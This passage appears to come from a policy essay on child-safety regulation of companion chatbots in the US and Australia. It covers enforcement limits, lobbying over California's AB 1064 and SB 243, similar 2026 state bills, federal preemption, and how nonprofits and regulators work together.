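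Public bodies are often short of people who understand the technology. An attorney general who investigates a chatbot may have to cover opioids, scams and price-fixing with the same staff. Jai Jaisimha, who co-founded the Transparency Coalition, said in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* that laws which only an attorney general can enforce are a problem where the office lacks "the manpower". He also said that attorneys general frequently have to ask their legislatures for money. Letting families sue too would reduce this problem, though industry groups say it encourages frivolous cases.

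Courts can also block child-safety laws. In 2023 a federal judge blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on how online services treat minors, before it took effect. Judge Conway declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at an early stage of that case, but her decision doesn't settle whether a law restricting chatbots would survive a free-speech challenge. Design rules, such as time limits and age checks, may be more likely to survive than bans on particular topics, but they can also restrict speech.

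### Who lobbied against AB 1064

A public body can act only within the law, so companies have good reason to influence the law. For example, California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm. Trade groups campaigned against the bill with advertisements, opinion articles and letters, saying it would affect many useful AI products, including educational ones. One of the groups was TechNet, whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*).

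Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October, saying it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children's use of these products. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accused him of siding with Big Tech. Although his argument echoed the industry's, that doesn't show that lobbying persuaded him, and the argument was reasonable. A chatbot that passes 1,000 tests may still fail in the next conversation, so a cautious company could hardly ever be sure that its product was incapable of harm. A duty to take reasonable precautions would have been easier to meet and enforce.

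Newsom signed SB 243 instead. Some trade groups had come to support it as the milder alternative, while Common Sense Media and other advocates had withdrawn their support because they thought the legislature had weakened it. Lima-Strong reports that the governor's office was consulted on the last amendments. The stricter bill may therefore have helped the industry accept the weaker one.

In early 2026, very similar chatbot bills appeared in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. They resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but Transformer found differences that would help companies. Except in Georgia, the bills exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could exclude some Google and Meta products. The bills also limited who could sue, and some protected children only if the company was nearly certain that a user was a minor.

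Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the legislators who sponsored the bills answered Transformer's questions about whether the company had helped write them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". The Chamber objected to the bills' rules on recognising minors, saying that even Hawaii's version could force companies to verify ages or collect excessive data about users.

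State legislators often copy one another's bills, so similar wording alone is weak evidence that a company wrote them. The shared exemptions are more suspicious because they are not in the Oregon law. Still, they show only that somebody coordinated the changes, not that Google did. Legislators could make such influence easier to judge by publishing the drafts and amendments that companies send them.

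### Could Congress override the states?

By June 2026, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots. Companies complain that they can't follow dozens of different laws, which is fair if two states' requirements conflict. A federal law could solve the problem by setting one standard. But if it stopped states from adding stricter rules, a weak federal law would protect some children less well than their state does now.

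Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios that passing something "mediocre or weak" and then overriding the states was a "nonstarter" for child-safety advocates. Google, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, says federal law should require chatbots to state that they are not sentient and to direct users to help if they mention self-harm. It also wants a ban on gamified rewards for minors. These protections are useful but narrower than California's new rules.

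In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, though under the same order his proposed national law was not to override child-safety protections. The KIDS Act moved to the Senate in 2026 while legislators were still debating whether it should override state laws, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Protecting Kids from GenAI*. The Senate Judiciary Committee also approved the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from using companion chatbots. Committee members acknowledged that it would be hard to pass.

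### Why watchdogs and governments need each other

eSafety relied on private watchdogs when it argued that storage services should look for known abuse images. Nonprofits such as the IWF verify the images and supply the hashes, and the regulator cited the IWF's figures as evidence that offenders were using these services. Chub AI said that all 47 of its confirmed reports of child sexual exploitation material over three months came from "trusted flaggers", meaning outside experts.

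Nonprofits and journalists can also start work before a regulator has legal grounds to act. Reuters published Meta's chatbot policy without a subpoena, and the attorneys general protested within weeks. A campaign group's tests can give a prosecutor grounds to demand a company's records.

Private watchdogs can in turn use what regulators find. eSafety found that half of Nomi's models had no filter for new child sexual abuse material in their output, and that its main model had none for pornography. Testers could use this to decide where to look next, although testing for abuse material itself may be illegal. After a regulator has moved on to another case, nonprofits can also check whether the company has kept its promises.

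One risk of this cooperation is that if a regulator uses a nonprofit's ratings to choose which companies to investigate, any favour the nonprofit shows its funders will affect those choices. The nonprofit could spare a funder a subpoena by rating it leniently, or bring one on a competitor with a harsh rating. Regulators can guard against this by also demanding records from some companies that scored well.
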